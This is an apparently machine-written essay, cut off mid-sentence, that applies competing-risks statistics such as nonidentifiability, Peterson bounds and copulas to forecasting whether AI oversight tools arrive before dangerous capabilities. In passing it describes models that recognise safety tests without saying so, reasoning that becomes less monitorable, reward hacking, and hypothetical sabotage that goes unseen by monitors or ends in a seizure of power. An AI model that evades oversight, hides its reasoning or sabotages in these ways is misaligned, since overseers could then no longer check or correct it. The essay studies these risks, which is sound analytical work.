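# Forecasting whether AI oversight arrives before dangerous capabilities: what competing-risks theory allows

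## What is racing against what, and does the first arrival end the race?

Competing-risks theory is the branch of statistics that studies which of several possible events happens first, and when. Medical researchers often use it because a patient can die of cancer or of heart disease but not of both, and a doctor may want to know how likely each is by a given age. People in AI safety often describe a similar race, in which the means of overseeing AI models, such as tools that detect deception, have to arrive before the models that would be dangerous without them. If this is a race, each side has some probability of winning. Whether anyone could estimate that probability from data depends a good deal on which two events are racing and whether the first to happen ends the race.

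In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of which patterns in a model's billions of internal numbers stand for which concepts, and how the model gets from a question to an answer. Amodei hoped for a checkup, something like a brain scan, with a high chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power. Interpretability was racing against what he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal, he wrote, was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

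There is a second finishing line in the same essay. Amodei also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which means by 2030 to 2035. Set the 2027 goal against geniuses in 2026 or 2027 and the race is about even. Set the later bet against them and interpretability could lose by years, which is what worried him. So the answer turns on which tool counts as having arrived. (Even "by 2027" is loose. It could mean before the year starts or before it ends.)

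Neither Amodei nor Anthropic appears to have publicly withdrawn or repeated the 2027 goal of interpretability that reliably finds most problems. In February 2026, Anthropic published a smaller promise to use interpretability in its checks of new models in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Behavioural methods are tests that look only at what a model writes and does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of old goals, gives this promise a target date of October 1 and "moderate confidence". On October 19 the company retired the larger goal that contained it. It reported that interpretability evidence now features in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and that it had stress-tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. The goals that Anthropic (2026) listed as current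 on that day include no dated target for interpretability. Adding some signal is far short of reliably finding most problems, so outsiders can't tell from the public record how close the 2027 goal is.

Researchers have also changed their goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, and now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had announced a similar pivot away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier. Lindsey's first reason for the change is that safety work needs interpretability now, so the change doesn't mean that interpretability is losing. But 2025 forecasts of when full mechanistic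 understanding would arrive were about a goal that neither team puts first any more.

Amodei's remedy has changed more visibly than his goal. In 2025 he wanted interpretability research to speed up, with export controls on chips providing perhaps an extra year or two. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up, and thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international deal. The two in effect disagree about how far behind oversight is, but they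 agree that the date of the dangerous capability is partly a matter of choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Any probability for the race therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how fast developers proceed.

### Two lines instead of two dates

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, gives each AI developer a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has developed or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful systems it can develop or deploy safely. The main goal is to keep the frontier inside the range, so nothing has to arrive on a particular day. A developer can extend the range (safety progress) or hold the frontier back (capability restraint), and it needs to know where both are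 (risk evaluation). Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that shows some of it (risk evaluation), and they must be able to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

The cave example shows how the language of races can mislead. The expedition needs the heat-lamp to have dealt with the next patch before they walk into it, and getting a lamp by a certain date doesn't guarantee that. Similarly, a new oversight tool can extend a developer's safety range and still leave it worse off than a year before, if the frontier moved further than that range did.

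The obvious objection is that developers have different frontiers and different safety ranges, and, as Carlsmith acknowledges, everybody's safety depends on all of them. One developer may be careful while another is not, and each may take more risk for fear of the other getting ahead. Critics also find the term "safety range" ambiguous. It could mean the most capable system a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, or the most capable one it could deploy safely given how companies really behave, which may be a lot lower. Carlsmith lists the standard for being "able" to do something safely among the complexities he leaves out, along with the possibility that a developer who can build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way of doing it. I think these are fair simplifications in what he presents as a toy model, but they do more harm when somebody wants a numerical estimate.

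A race between dates is hard to define when there are several developers, because one developer with the dangerous model is enough to create the danger, while a good detector at one developer doesn't protect anybody from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers could each build the dangerous model, and that each had an 80% chance of having a working detector before it did. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that all five would have a detector in time would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their outcomes are surely linked, and the real figure would probably be higher. It would still be below 80% unless all five always succeeded or failed together.

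### The vocabulary of arrival times

Statisticians start from dates, so both events must be defined precisely enough to date. The *oversight event* is the moment when a stated oversight tool first meets a stated standard, and T_S is its arrival time. The *capability event* is the moment when a model first has a stated dangerous capability, and T_C is its arrival time. For example, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of having an in-house method for finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty put together. It then compared its automated system with the bounty hunters on 8 questions and 3 generations of safeguards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations, and the company dates the goal's completion to October 6, 2026. A sceptic can object that Anthropic both set the standard and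 judged whether it was met, but the event has a date. A goal such as "reliably detect most model problems" would need much more detailed wording before it could have one.

The two events in this example, along with their thresholds and forecasts, are invented for illustration. The oversight event happens when a detector that reads a model's internal activity first catches 95% of the planted lies in a fixed public test, with at most 1% false alarms, on the most capable model on sale that day. The capability event happens when a model first completes a hidden act of sabotage in half the runs of a fixed exercise while the people and programs watching its output miss it. Forecasters give the oversight event a median arrival of 6 years from now and the capability event a median of 4.

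T_S and T_C are both *latent* arrival times, meaning when each event would happen if the other did not prevent or hide it. If a rogue model wrecks the laboratory in year 4, nobody learns when the laboratory's detector would have passed.

The *survival function* of T_C, written P(T_C > t), is the probability that the capability event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. If the median is 4 years, P(T_C > 4) is 0.5. The curve for one event taken by itself describes that event's *marginal* distribution, or marginal timeline. The median is only one point on the curve, so very different curves can have the same median.

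The *hazard* is the rate at which an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. For a very short stretch of time dt,

h_C(t) = P(t ≤ T_C < t + dt, given T_C ≥ t) / dt.

A constant hazard equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the median time to the event, or 0.173 per year for the capability event and 0.116 for the oversight event. Real hazards are unlikely to stay constant, especially if AI speeds up AI research, but assuming they do keeps the arithmetic simple.

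The *cause-specific hazard* has one more condition in it. It is the rate at which one event happens now, given that *neither* event has happened yet:

λ_C(t) = P(t ≤ T_C < t + dt, given T_C ≥ t and T_S ≥ t) / dt.

The two hazards are equal when the two arrival times are independent, but they can differ when the times are dependent. Suppose all research is fast in some futures and slow in others. The futures in which no detector has passed by year 5 are then mostly slow ones, so the capability event is less likely to happen in the next month in those futures than across all futures at year 5.

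*Cumulative incidence* is the probability that an event has happened by a date and was the first to happen. For the capability event it is P(T_C ≤ t and T_C < T_S). To compute it, take each short stretch of time up to t, multiply the probability that neither event has happened so far by the cause-specific hazard, and add up the results:

I_C(t) = ∫ P(T_S > u and T_C > u) · λ_C(u) du, with u running from 0 to t.

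The rows below illustrate the difference using the invented example at year 4. They assume constant hazards and, only for the sake of calculation, independent arrival times.

| | Has happened by year 4 | Has happened by year 4 and came first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability event | 50% | 41% |
| Oversight event | 37% | 27% |

In the remaining 31% or so, neither event has happened. Two forecasters who say "50% by year 4" and "41% by year 4" may agree about everything but be answering different questions.

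The *joint distribution* gives the probabilities of all pairs of arrival times, including how the two times depend on each other. The probability that oversight arrives before dangerous capabilities, P(T_S < T_C), comes from this joint distribution and cannot be calculated from the two marginal timelines alone. Records of which event came first cannot by themselves determine the latent timelines, by a theorem of competing-risks statistics.

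*Censoring* means knowing only that an arrival time lies beyond some date, or between two dates. It is common in AI data. If a developer tests its models only when they are ready for release, and finds a capability in the latest model that it did not find in the previous one, then the capability arrived sometime between the two tests. If an event has not happened yet, we know only that its arrival time is later than today.

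### Does the first event stop the second?

In the classic setting of *competing risks*, whichever event comes first prevents the other or hides it. An AI case fits this setting only if oversight and dangerous capability can each do this to the other. Suppose a model becomes able to deceive its overseers before they have a detector. It may then also be able to recognise the detector's test and behave differently during it, so nobody can say when the detector would have met its standard. Now suppose the detector comes first and the developer uses it to halt every training run that shows signs of deception. The dangerous model never appears, and T_C, the time at which the dangerous capability would have arrived, stays unknown. In both scenarios, the first arrival ends the race or at least prevents anyone from observing the second.

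Often only one of the events is terminal, a case statisticians call *semi-competing risks*. The standard example comes from cancer research, where a patient can relapse and later die, but a patient who has died cannot relapse. The AI equivalent is a capability drastic enough to end the work on oversight. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, put a one-in-three chance on superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. If such a system seized power, human overseers would not finish their detectors afterwards, but a detector that came first would not by itself stop anybody from building the system. An observer can therefore eventually see both dates if oversight comes first, but at most one if the capability does.

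In many milder races, the first arrival doesn't end the race, and both events are eventually observed. For example, some models recognise a safety test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can reveal this. The researchers trained one copy of a model to turn internal activity into ordinary sentences and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from those sentences, so the sentences had to carry real information. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model took its situation to be a test but didn't write that it did. Models could presumably do this before anyone could detect it, but that didn't prevent researchers from developing a way to detect it later. The researchers support their case studies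 with independent methods, which is good evidence that the tool sometimes works, though a few case studies don't show that it meets any fixed standard of reliability.

In this kind of race, the order of arrival matters less than the length of the gap, T_S − T_C, and what happens during it. The probability that one arrives before the other does not tell us how long the gap will be. In the invented example, under the same assumptions of constant hazards and independence, the median gap is about 1.6 years, not the two years between the medians, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the dangerous capability exists for more than five years before the detector does.

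Finally, an event may never happen. Full mechanistic understanding of a large model might be impossible, or the teams that could achieve it might turn to other work, as Lindsey's team and Smith's partly have. On the capability side, governments could permanently ban the dangerous model, though Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable. Statisticians handle this by giving the arrival time some probability of being infinite. If there is a 20% chance that the detector never comes, a median of 6 years means that it arrives within 6 years in 62.5% of the futures in which it comes at all. The probabilities of "oversight first" and "capability first" also no longer add up to 100%, because it's possible that neither ever arrives. A forecaster who calculates the chance of danger by subtracting the probability of "oversight first" from one will therefore overstate it.

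A race between "deception" and "detection" can fit any of these four structures, depending on how severe the capability is. The invented sabotage exercise words the capability event as a test result. A model can pass that test in a laboratory without ending the race, so both events can be observed, unless the model's skill at hiding also invalidates the test of the detector. If the capability event were instead a successful seizure of power, it would end the race.

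### Adequate for which model?

A date suits an event that can't be reversed, such as a death or the first time a detector passes a test. A tool that is adequate for this year's model can fail on next year's, so a single date doesn't suit adequacy.

This has already begun to happen with the simplest oversight tool, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The same tool therefore reveals less than it did. Tools that read internal activity, like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, may restore some of that visibility. The gap between what models can hide and what overseers can see would then have closed, opened and partly closed again,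 and it is hard to say which of those dates is T_S.

Oversight and dangerous capabilities are in a series of races, and winning the first few does not settle the rest. Researchers who are fairly happy with today's models tend to worry about the later races. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Christiano, in Patel's summary, expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to help for the next few model generations, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Carlsmith's later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* states the general requirement that each stage of development must allow enough time to make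 the next stage safe.

The invented example shows how a single date can mislead. Suppose the detector passes its test in year 3 on the best model then on sale. A new model defeats it in year 4, and the repair takes until year 6. In year 5, a model passes the sabotage exercise. By the definitions, T_S is 3 and T_C is 5, so a forecast that oversight would come first counts as correct, even though there was no working detector when the dangerous model appeared.

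A forecaster can fix the standard for working oversight, say on one named model. The event then has a clear date, but that date means less as the model goes out of use. Alternatively, the standard can move with the frontier, which keeps it meaningful but may leave no single date to forecast. In Carlsmith's terms, the forecast would then be about whether the safety range covers the capability frontier at T_C, regardless of how the two compared earlier. That seems closer to what people fear when they talk about the race, but it is harder to forecast because it requires estimating how long an oversight tool will keep working as well as when it will first work.

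Even a tool that can always be made to work on the next model leaves gaps in oversight. Anthropic warned in its retired goal that applying interpretability techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time to its first release. If a developer released a new model every six months and needed two months to get its detector working on each, it would lack a working detector for a third of the time, long after the oversight event had officially happened. Delaying the public release by those two months would protect the public from the new model, but it would not cover the developer's own use of it. Under the same goal, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer could, and usually would, allow temporary internal deployment before the audit was complete.

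## What can records of first arrivals show, and what can they never show?

AI has only one history, so nobody will ever have records of many comparable races between oversight and dangerous capabilities. Asking what such records would reveal is still useful, because if a statistician couldn't learn something from the first arrivals in a thousand races, nobody will learn it from the first arrival in one.

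Suppose that an observer follows 100 comparable races for three years, using the invented detector test and sabotage exercise, and closes the file on each race as soon as either event happens. The observer writes down the date and which event it was, and nothing else. (These counts are a fresh invention and don't follow from the medians of 6 and 4 years.)

| Year | Undecided at the start | Oversight first | Capability first |
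|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 6 |

By the end of year three, oversight has come first in 30 races and the dangerous capability in 20, and 50 races are undecided.

### What the observer can estimate

The observer can calculate each cause-specific hazard by dividing the number of arrivals by the number of races still open. In year 2, oversight arrived in 10 of the 80 open races, a rate of 12.5% a year, and the capability arrived in 6, or 7.5%. With more races, the observer could calculate the hazards for each month or day.

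Cumulative incidence is even easier to calculate, because no races dropped out. Oversight had come first in 12% of races by the end of year 1, 22% by the end of year 2 and 30% by the end of year 3. If some races had dropped out early for unrelated reasons, the observer would calculate cumulative incidence from the hazards instead.

Medical statisticians do this routinely. *Competing risks as a multi-state model* (Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj, 2002) followed 5,983 Danish patients who had left hospital alive after a heart attack. Over the next two to four years, 1,659 died: 536 suddenly and 725 less suddenly from cardiovascular causes, and 398 from other causes. The researchers could estimate the chance of each kind of death by each date without assuming anything about when a patient who died of a heart problem would otherwise have died of cancer.

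Records of first arrivals can also show the race probability, P(T_S < T_C), which is the level that the cumulative incidence of oversight eventually settles at. After three years the observer knows only that it lies between 30% and 80%, because oversight might win none of the 50 open races or all of them. It will be 60% if those races split the way the first 50 did, but that is a guess about hazards in later years. An observer who waits until every race is decided can count the wins instead. None of this depends on whether the two arrival times are independent.

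So first arrivals can supply the number that people usually want, if there are enough races. It is harder to tell when the detector would have passed its test in the 20 races that the capability won. A developer who wants to know how much a pause in capabilities would help needs the detector's timeline in a world where the dangerous model doesn't get there first. In medicine, the equivalent question is what would happen if doctors could remove one cause of death, which Andersen and colleagues trace back to Bernoulli in 1760. They think that data from a population in which every cause is present can't answer it without assumptions that nobody can verify.

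### Every record fits independence

The reason is a theorem that Tsiatis proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975). David Cox had reached the result earlier. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (Shih, Lo and Wilke, 2026) dates Cox's version to 1962, and the abstract of *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) refers to the "nonidentification theorem of Cox and Tsiatis".

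To prove this, let Q_S(t) be the probability that oversight comes first *and* arrives later than t, and let Q_C(t) be the same probability for the capability. An observer of first arrivals can learn nothing beyond these two curves. Assume for simplicity that every race is eventually decided. Then Q_S(t) + Q_C(t) is the probability that the race is still open at t.

The joint survival function, H(s, c) = P(T_S > s and T_C > c), can be pictured as the height of a landscape, with s running east and c running north. Tsiatis's first theorem is that, at each time t, Q_S falls at the same rate as H falls going east from the point (t, t), and Q_C falls at the same rate as H falls going north from it. First arrivals therefore depend only on the slopes along the diagonal, where s = c. The timeline of the detector by itself is H(t, 0), which runs along the southern edge, and the timeline of the dangerous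 capability by itself is H(0, t), which runs along the western edge. Two landscapes can have the same slopes along the diagonal and quite different edges.

The second theorem constructs one such landscape. Start from any record at all and compute its cause-specific hazards:

λ_S(t) = −Q_S′(t) / [Q_S(t) + Q_C(t)], and likewise λ_C(t).

Now invent two *independent* arrival times, T_S\* and T_C\*, and give them these hazards as their own:

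P(T_S\* > t) = exp(−∫ λ_S(u) du), with u running from 0 to t, and likewise for T_C\*.

Because the invented times are independent, the probability that neither event has happened by t is the product of the two survival functions, exp(−∫ [λ_S(u) + λ_C(u)] du). This equals Q_S(t) + Q_C(t), the real probability that neither has happened by t. Multiplying this by λ_S(t) gives −Q_S′(t), the rate at which oversight actually comes first at time t. The same calculation with λ_C(t) gives the rate for capabilities, so the invented pair reproduces the whole record.

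The same independent pair would fit whether the real arrival times were closely linked or not linked at all. Tsiatis noted that researchers who had assumed independence often ended their papers pleased with how well the model matched the data. That match is no evidence for independence, because an independent model can match any record of first arrivals. A bigger sample doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that Q_S and Q_C are known exactly. Sorting the races into groups, such as by country or size of developer, doesn't help by itself either, because the same construction works inside each group.

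### Tsiatis's example, and a problem with it

Tsiatis showed how wrong an analyst could be using the joint survival function exp(−0.1x − 0.2y − dxy), where x and y are times for the first and second risk and d sets the strength of the dependence. Setting y = 0 leaves exp(−0.1x), so the first risk's true timeline does not depend on d. The true probability that the first risk has not occurred by time 4 is exp(−0.4), or 0.67.

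The analyst sees only first arrivals. By the first theorem, the cause-specific hazard of the first risk at time t is 0.1 + dt. An analyst who assumes independence treats this as the ordinary hazard, integrates it, and gets a survival probability of exp(−0.1t − dt²/2). At time 4 this probability is 0.57 when d is 0.02, and 0.30 when d is 0.1. Tsiatis plotted these two values of d, and the error seems severe at the larger one.

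The second is also impossible, because with d = 0.1 the formula puts the probability that both events have happened by time 1 at about −5%. To give valid probabilities, d can't be larger than 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. At that limit, the comparison is 0.67 against 0.57, which is a noticeable error but not a huge one. The theorem doesn't depend on this example, so it still holds, and other kinds of dependence can produce larger errors.

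If one event tends to come late when the other comes early, as in Tsiatis's function, an analyst who assumes independence expects the event of interest too soon. If the two events tend to come early or late together, the analyst expects it too late. *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves* (Slud and Rubinstein, 1983) illustrates both errors. In its example, a population is divided into five equal groups, with the event of interest happening at rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the competing event at rates of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. When 20% of the population should still be waiting for the event of interest, an analysis that assumes independence gives 31%. With the competing rates in reverse order, it gives 9%.

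They also found that, among the many examples of this kind they tried, the error was large only when the two rates were strongly linked and the competing event came first very often (about two times in three in the cases above). I doubt this makes it safe to assume independence for AI. In the races people worry about, the dangerous capability has a good chance of arriving first, and a link between the two sides is quite plausible when the same researchers, chips and models contribute to both.

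### How much the record leaves open

If first arrivals can't fix the detector's timeline, they can at least fence it in. Arthur Peterson published the fence in 1976, and it takes one line to derive. The detector can arrive by year three in two ways:

P(T_S ≤ 3) = P(T_S ≤ 3 and oversight first) + P(T_S ≤ 3 and capability first).

The first term is 0.30, taken directly from the records. The second covers races in which the capability came first but the detector would still have arrived by year three. The capability came first in 20 races, so this term is between 0 and 0.20. The marginal chance of oversight by year three is therefore between 0.30 and 0.50. By the same reasoning, the marginal chance of the dangerous capability is between 0.20 and 0.50. The 50 open races add no uncertainty, because we know neither event has happened in them.

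Assuming that the two arrival times are independent gives a single value between the bounds. If the two cause-specific hazards keep a constant ratio of 3 to 2, which is roughly true of the table above, oversight accounts for 60% of the total hazard. Half of the races are still open at year three, so the detector's survival probability is 0.5 raised to the power 0.6, or 0.66, and its chance of having arrived is 0.34. This amounts to assuming that the detector would have arrived by year three in 4 of the 20 races that it lost. The lower bound assumes none of them, and the upper bound assumes all 20. Either extreme is plausible. The capability could have won because the developer gave its oversight team too few resources, leaving the detector far from ready. Or those may have been the races in which all research was going fast, and the detector was a month away.

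The 0.34 comes from the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method that treats the races won by the capability as if the observer had merely lost track of them. Andersen and colleagues complain that medical papers have widely used this kind of figure as the chance of dying from a given cause. The actual chance, when other causes also operate, can't be higher than this figure and is usually lower, and in this example it is 0.30.

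The width of Peterson's bounds equals the share of races that the other event has won, so the bounds widen as that event wins more races. Suppose the last 50 races finish and split 30 to 20, like the first 50. The race probability is now settled at 60%, but the marginal chance that the detector would have arrived by that date could be anything from 60% to 100%, a range twice as wide as before. A million races with the same split would give a very precise estimate of the 60% but leave the range unchanged.

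Assume that the forecasters' medians are correct, at 6 years for the detector and 4 for the dangerous capability, and that the hazards are constant and the two times independent. A statistician who saw only the first arrivals from an unlimited number of races, and made no assumptions, could say that the capability's median is between 2.4 and 6.2 years and that the detector's is at least 2.4 years. Half of the races are over by 2.4 years, so neither event can have arrived in more than half of them before then. The records put no upper limit on the detector's median, because the detector wins fewer than half of all races and might never have arrived in the rest.

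### Narrower bounds, at a price

A curve can stay between Peterson's bounds and still be an impossible timeline. By the end of year 2 in the table, oversight had come first in 22 races and the capability in 14, so the bounds are 0.22 and 0.36. At the end of year 3 they are 0.30 and 0.50. A curve that passes through 0.35 and then 0.37 on those dates stays within both pairs of bounds, but it rises too little. The observer saw 8 detectors pass during year 3, so the detector's timeline must rise by at least 0.08 that year, from 0.35 to 0.43 or more.

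Bedford and Meilijson (1997), in *A Characterization of Marginal Distributions of (Possibly Dependent) Lifetime Variables*, state the general rule, which they credit to Martin Crowder, that the gap between the timeline and its lower bound must never shrink. They then proved that a timeline is possible exactly when it meets this rule and a technical condition on how the curve may touch its upper bound. They also showed that if the analyst assumes a constant hazard, the hazards that fit the record form an interval. In the forecasters' example, assuming a constant hazard for the detector narrows the range for its median from "2.4 years to never" to between 2.4 and 6 years. Most of that narrowing comes from the assumption, and the true median is at the slow end of the range.

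A more direct approach is to limit the dependence itself, which Slud and Rubinstein did with a ratio, ρ. Among races in which the detector hasn't arrived by time t, ρ(t) is the detector's hazard where the dangerous capability has already arrived, divided by its hazard where the capability hasn't. If ρ is always 1, the usual calculation under independence is correct. If ρ is 0, the detector never arrives after losing, which gives one of Peterson's bounds. If ρ is infinite, the detector arrives immediately after losing, which gives the other. An analyst who assumes that ρ stays between, for example, one half and 2 gets bounds that lie between Peterson's.

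They tried it on 167 men from a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes, 113 from heart attacks and 54 from strokes or blood clots in the lung. Peterson's bounds on the chance of not having died of a heart attack by month 51 were 0.17 and 0.43. Keeping ρ between 0.5 and 2 narrowed them to 0.26 and 0.36, while assuming independence gives 0.31. In the invented record of 100 races, with constant hazards, the same limits on ρ narrow the range from 0.30–0.50 to 0.32–0.37.

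In 1988 John Klein and Melvin Moeschberger narrowed the bounds using concordance instead. Two races picked at random are concordant if the one with the earlier detector also has the earlier dangerous capability. The analyst chooses a family of joint distributions and states how often pairs are likely to be concordant. With a common family named after David Clayton, and again with constant hazards, a concordance between 50% and 75% would put the chance of a detector by year three between 0.34 and 0.40. A different family with the same concordance can give different numbers.

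In each case, the bounds narrow because of the analyst's opinion about the races that the detector lost, and first arrivals can't show whether that opinion is correct. Shih and colleagues point out that the bounds are wide and uninformative without restrictions, and that the restrictions that would narrow them can't be tested. *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (2026) describes restrictions that data could at least contradict, but these need more information than a date and a type. Experts can still argue over an opinion about ρ, such as "the detector would have been at most twice as likely to arrive in the races it lost", whereas analysts tend to assume independence without saying so.

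### The war on cancer

American death certificates provide the largest demonstration that this matters. President Nixon declared war on cancer in 1971, and thirty years later many people thought the war had failed. Age-adjusted cancer deaths had barely changed, from 198.7 per 100,000 in 1973 to 198.6 in 2000, while deaths from heart disease and strokes had fallen dramatically. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) asked whether the fall in deaths from heart disease and strokes was hiding progress against cancer. Smoking and obesity, for example, raise the risk of both cancer and heart disease. If medicine saves a smoker from a heart attack at 60, that smoker may well die of cancer at 70, and the cancer statistics will look worse even though cancer has become no harder to treat.

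One study combined death records with census counts for 1970, 1980, 1990 and 2000, for people over 45, and stopped following anyone at 80. For white men alone, this gave about 40 million observations in each of the years 1970 and 2000. Even with that much data, Peterson's bounds were too wide to show whether survival from cancer had gone up or down. For example, if 15% of people have died of cardiovascular disease by age 60 and 10% have died of cancer, then between 75% and 90% would have survived to that age if cancer had been the only risk.

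So the two economists added the assumption that between 1970 and a later year, the latent time until death from cancer was multiplied by one constant factor for everybody in a group, and the latent time until death from cardiovascular disease by another. They assumed nothing about the dependence between the two diseases, but they did assume that other causes of death were independent of both. An earlier draft of the paper, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004), compared the results with what independence would give.

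| Increase in time until death from cancer, 1970 to 2000 | Assuming independence | Leaving dependence open |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6% | 13% to 15% |
| White women | 9% | 20% to 21% |
| Black men | 0% to 3% | 7% |
| Black women | 0% to 3% | 16% |

The estimated progress at least doubled in every group, though the figures for black Americans are less reliable because the census and death certificates record their ages less accurately. For lung cancer, even the sign of the draft's estimate changed. Assuming independence, white men's time until death from lung cancer had fallen by about 3%, but without that assumption it had risen by about 18%.

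The new figures are very precise, but that precision comes from assuming constant factors. In Honoré and Lleras-Muney's *Supplement* to the published paper (2006), a generous allowance for sampling error widens the range for white men to between 11% and 25%, which hardly changes the conclusion. But if the factor for cardiovascular disease is allowed to vary, the factor for cancer among white men could be anything from 0.65 to 2.12, so the time until death from cancer could have shrunk by about a third or more than doubled. I think the study is convincing that independence was a bad assumption for cancer, but less convincing about the size of the progress.

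Trends in AI races can mislead in the same way. Suppose developers slow down, as Amodei wants, and dangerous capabilities arrive later. More races would stay undecided for longer, and the additional undecided races may be those in which the detector is unusually hard to build. If so, the recorded rate at which detectors arrive would fall, and people could wrongly conclude that oversight research was stagnating, even if every team was working as well as before.

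### Do latent times mean anything?

Some statisticians think this effort goes into estimating something that doesn't exist. Ross Prentice and colleagues objected in 1978 that latent times, besides being impossible to identify from data, bring in unwarranted assumptions and lack a physical interpretation. They wanted to build the analysis on cause-specific hazards, which describe what people can observe. For example, a patient who has died of cancer has no date of death from heart disease. When that death would have happened depends on how we imagine the cancer being prevented or cured. If the patient had never smoked, their heart would have been healthier too, but a harsh drug that cured the cancer might have weakened it.

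The objection seems right for the most severe capability events. Suppose a rogue model wrecks the laboratory before the detector passes its test. The date the detector would otherwise have passed depends on what prevented the wreck. If the government had banned the model, funding for detecting its lies might have ended. If the developer had paused voluntarily, it might have moved half its staff to the detector. If the model had failed by luck, work would have gone on as before. Each case gives a different T_S, so there is no single hidden date that better statistical methods could recover.

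The objection doesn't affect the race probability, because every decided race has a first arrival, with or without latent times. For policy, though, the objection goes slightly too far. Anyone who proposes a pause is making a claim about a world in which the dangerous capability comes later, and they can't avoid that hypothetical by calling it unphysical. They can, however, specify which pause they mean and what happens to the oversight teams during it. Tsiatis similarly concluded that a realistic treatment needed a more delicate analysis of the biology than latent times could provide.

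Where an observer can see both events, as with the sabotage exercise, most of the objection no longer applies, because T_S is then an actual calendar date. Suppose the observer had kept tracking the 20 races that the capability won, and had seen the detector pass by the end of year three in 9 of them. The marginal chance of a detector by year three would then be 39 out of 100 by direct count, without Peterson's bounds or an assumption about ρ. With enough complete pairs of dates, the observer could also estimate the dependence.

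The objection is partly right. The 9 detectors arrived after the dangerous model already existed, which may have affected their timing. For example, a successful sabotage exercise could frighten developers into spending much more on detection. The observed dates would then be accurate for races that are left to run, but earlier than the dates we would see if developers held the dangerous model back.

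## What do two separate timelines say about which event comes first?

Unlike the observer of the 100 races, forecasters usually have a timeline for each event, perhaps from two different groups of experts, but no record of which event tends to come first. The two timelines don't determine the race probability, but they rule out some values.

Suppose that the dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in year 2, 4 or 6, and the detector in year 3, 5 or 7. If both are early together or late together, the possible pairs of capability year and detector year are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7), and the detector always arrives a year too late. If the pairs are instead (4, 3), (6, 5) and (2, 7), neither timeline has changed, but the detector arrives first in two of the three cases. If the two times were independent, the detector would have a one in three chance of arriving first.

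### Copulas

The thing that changed between those pairings is the *copula*, the function that joins two marginal timelines into a joint distribution. Write F_S(t) for the probability that the oversight event has happened by time t, and F_C(t) for the capability event. A copula C takes these two probabilities and returns the probability that both events have happened:

P(T_S ≤ s and T_C ≤ c) = C(F_S(s), F_C(c)).

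Sklar introduced copulas in 1959 and proved that every joint distribution can be written as a copula applied to its separate distributions. He also proved the converse, that any copula can join any two timelines, so a forecaster who knows both timelines exactly still can't rule out any copula.

In the running example, the median arrival times are still 6 years for the detector and 4 years for the dangerous capability. From here on, both times are also *lognormal*, which means that the logarithm of each time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. The capability then has an 80% chance of arriving between 1.4 and 11.2 years from now, and the detector has the same chance of arriving between 2.2 and 16.7 years from now. AI forecasts often have ranges this wide.

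By year 4, the capability has a 50% chance of having arrived and the detector a 31% chance. The chance that both have arrived depends on the copula C(u, v), where u and v are those two chances. If the events are independent, C(u, v) is uv, which gives 15%. If they always come early or late together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, which gives 31%. If one is always early when the other is late, C(u, v) is the larger of u + v − 1 and zero, which here gives zero. Every other copula lies between these last two.

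### The bounds

Pick any date t. If the detector has arrived by then and the dangerous capability hasn't, the detector came first. So

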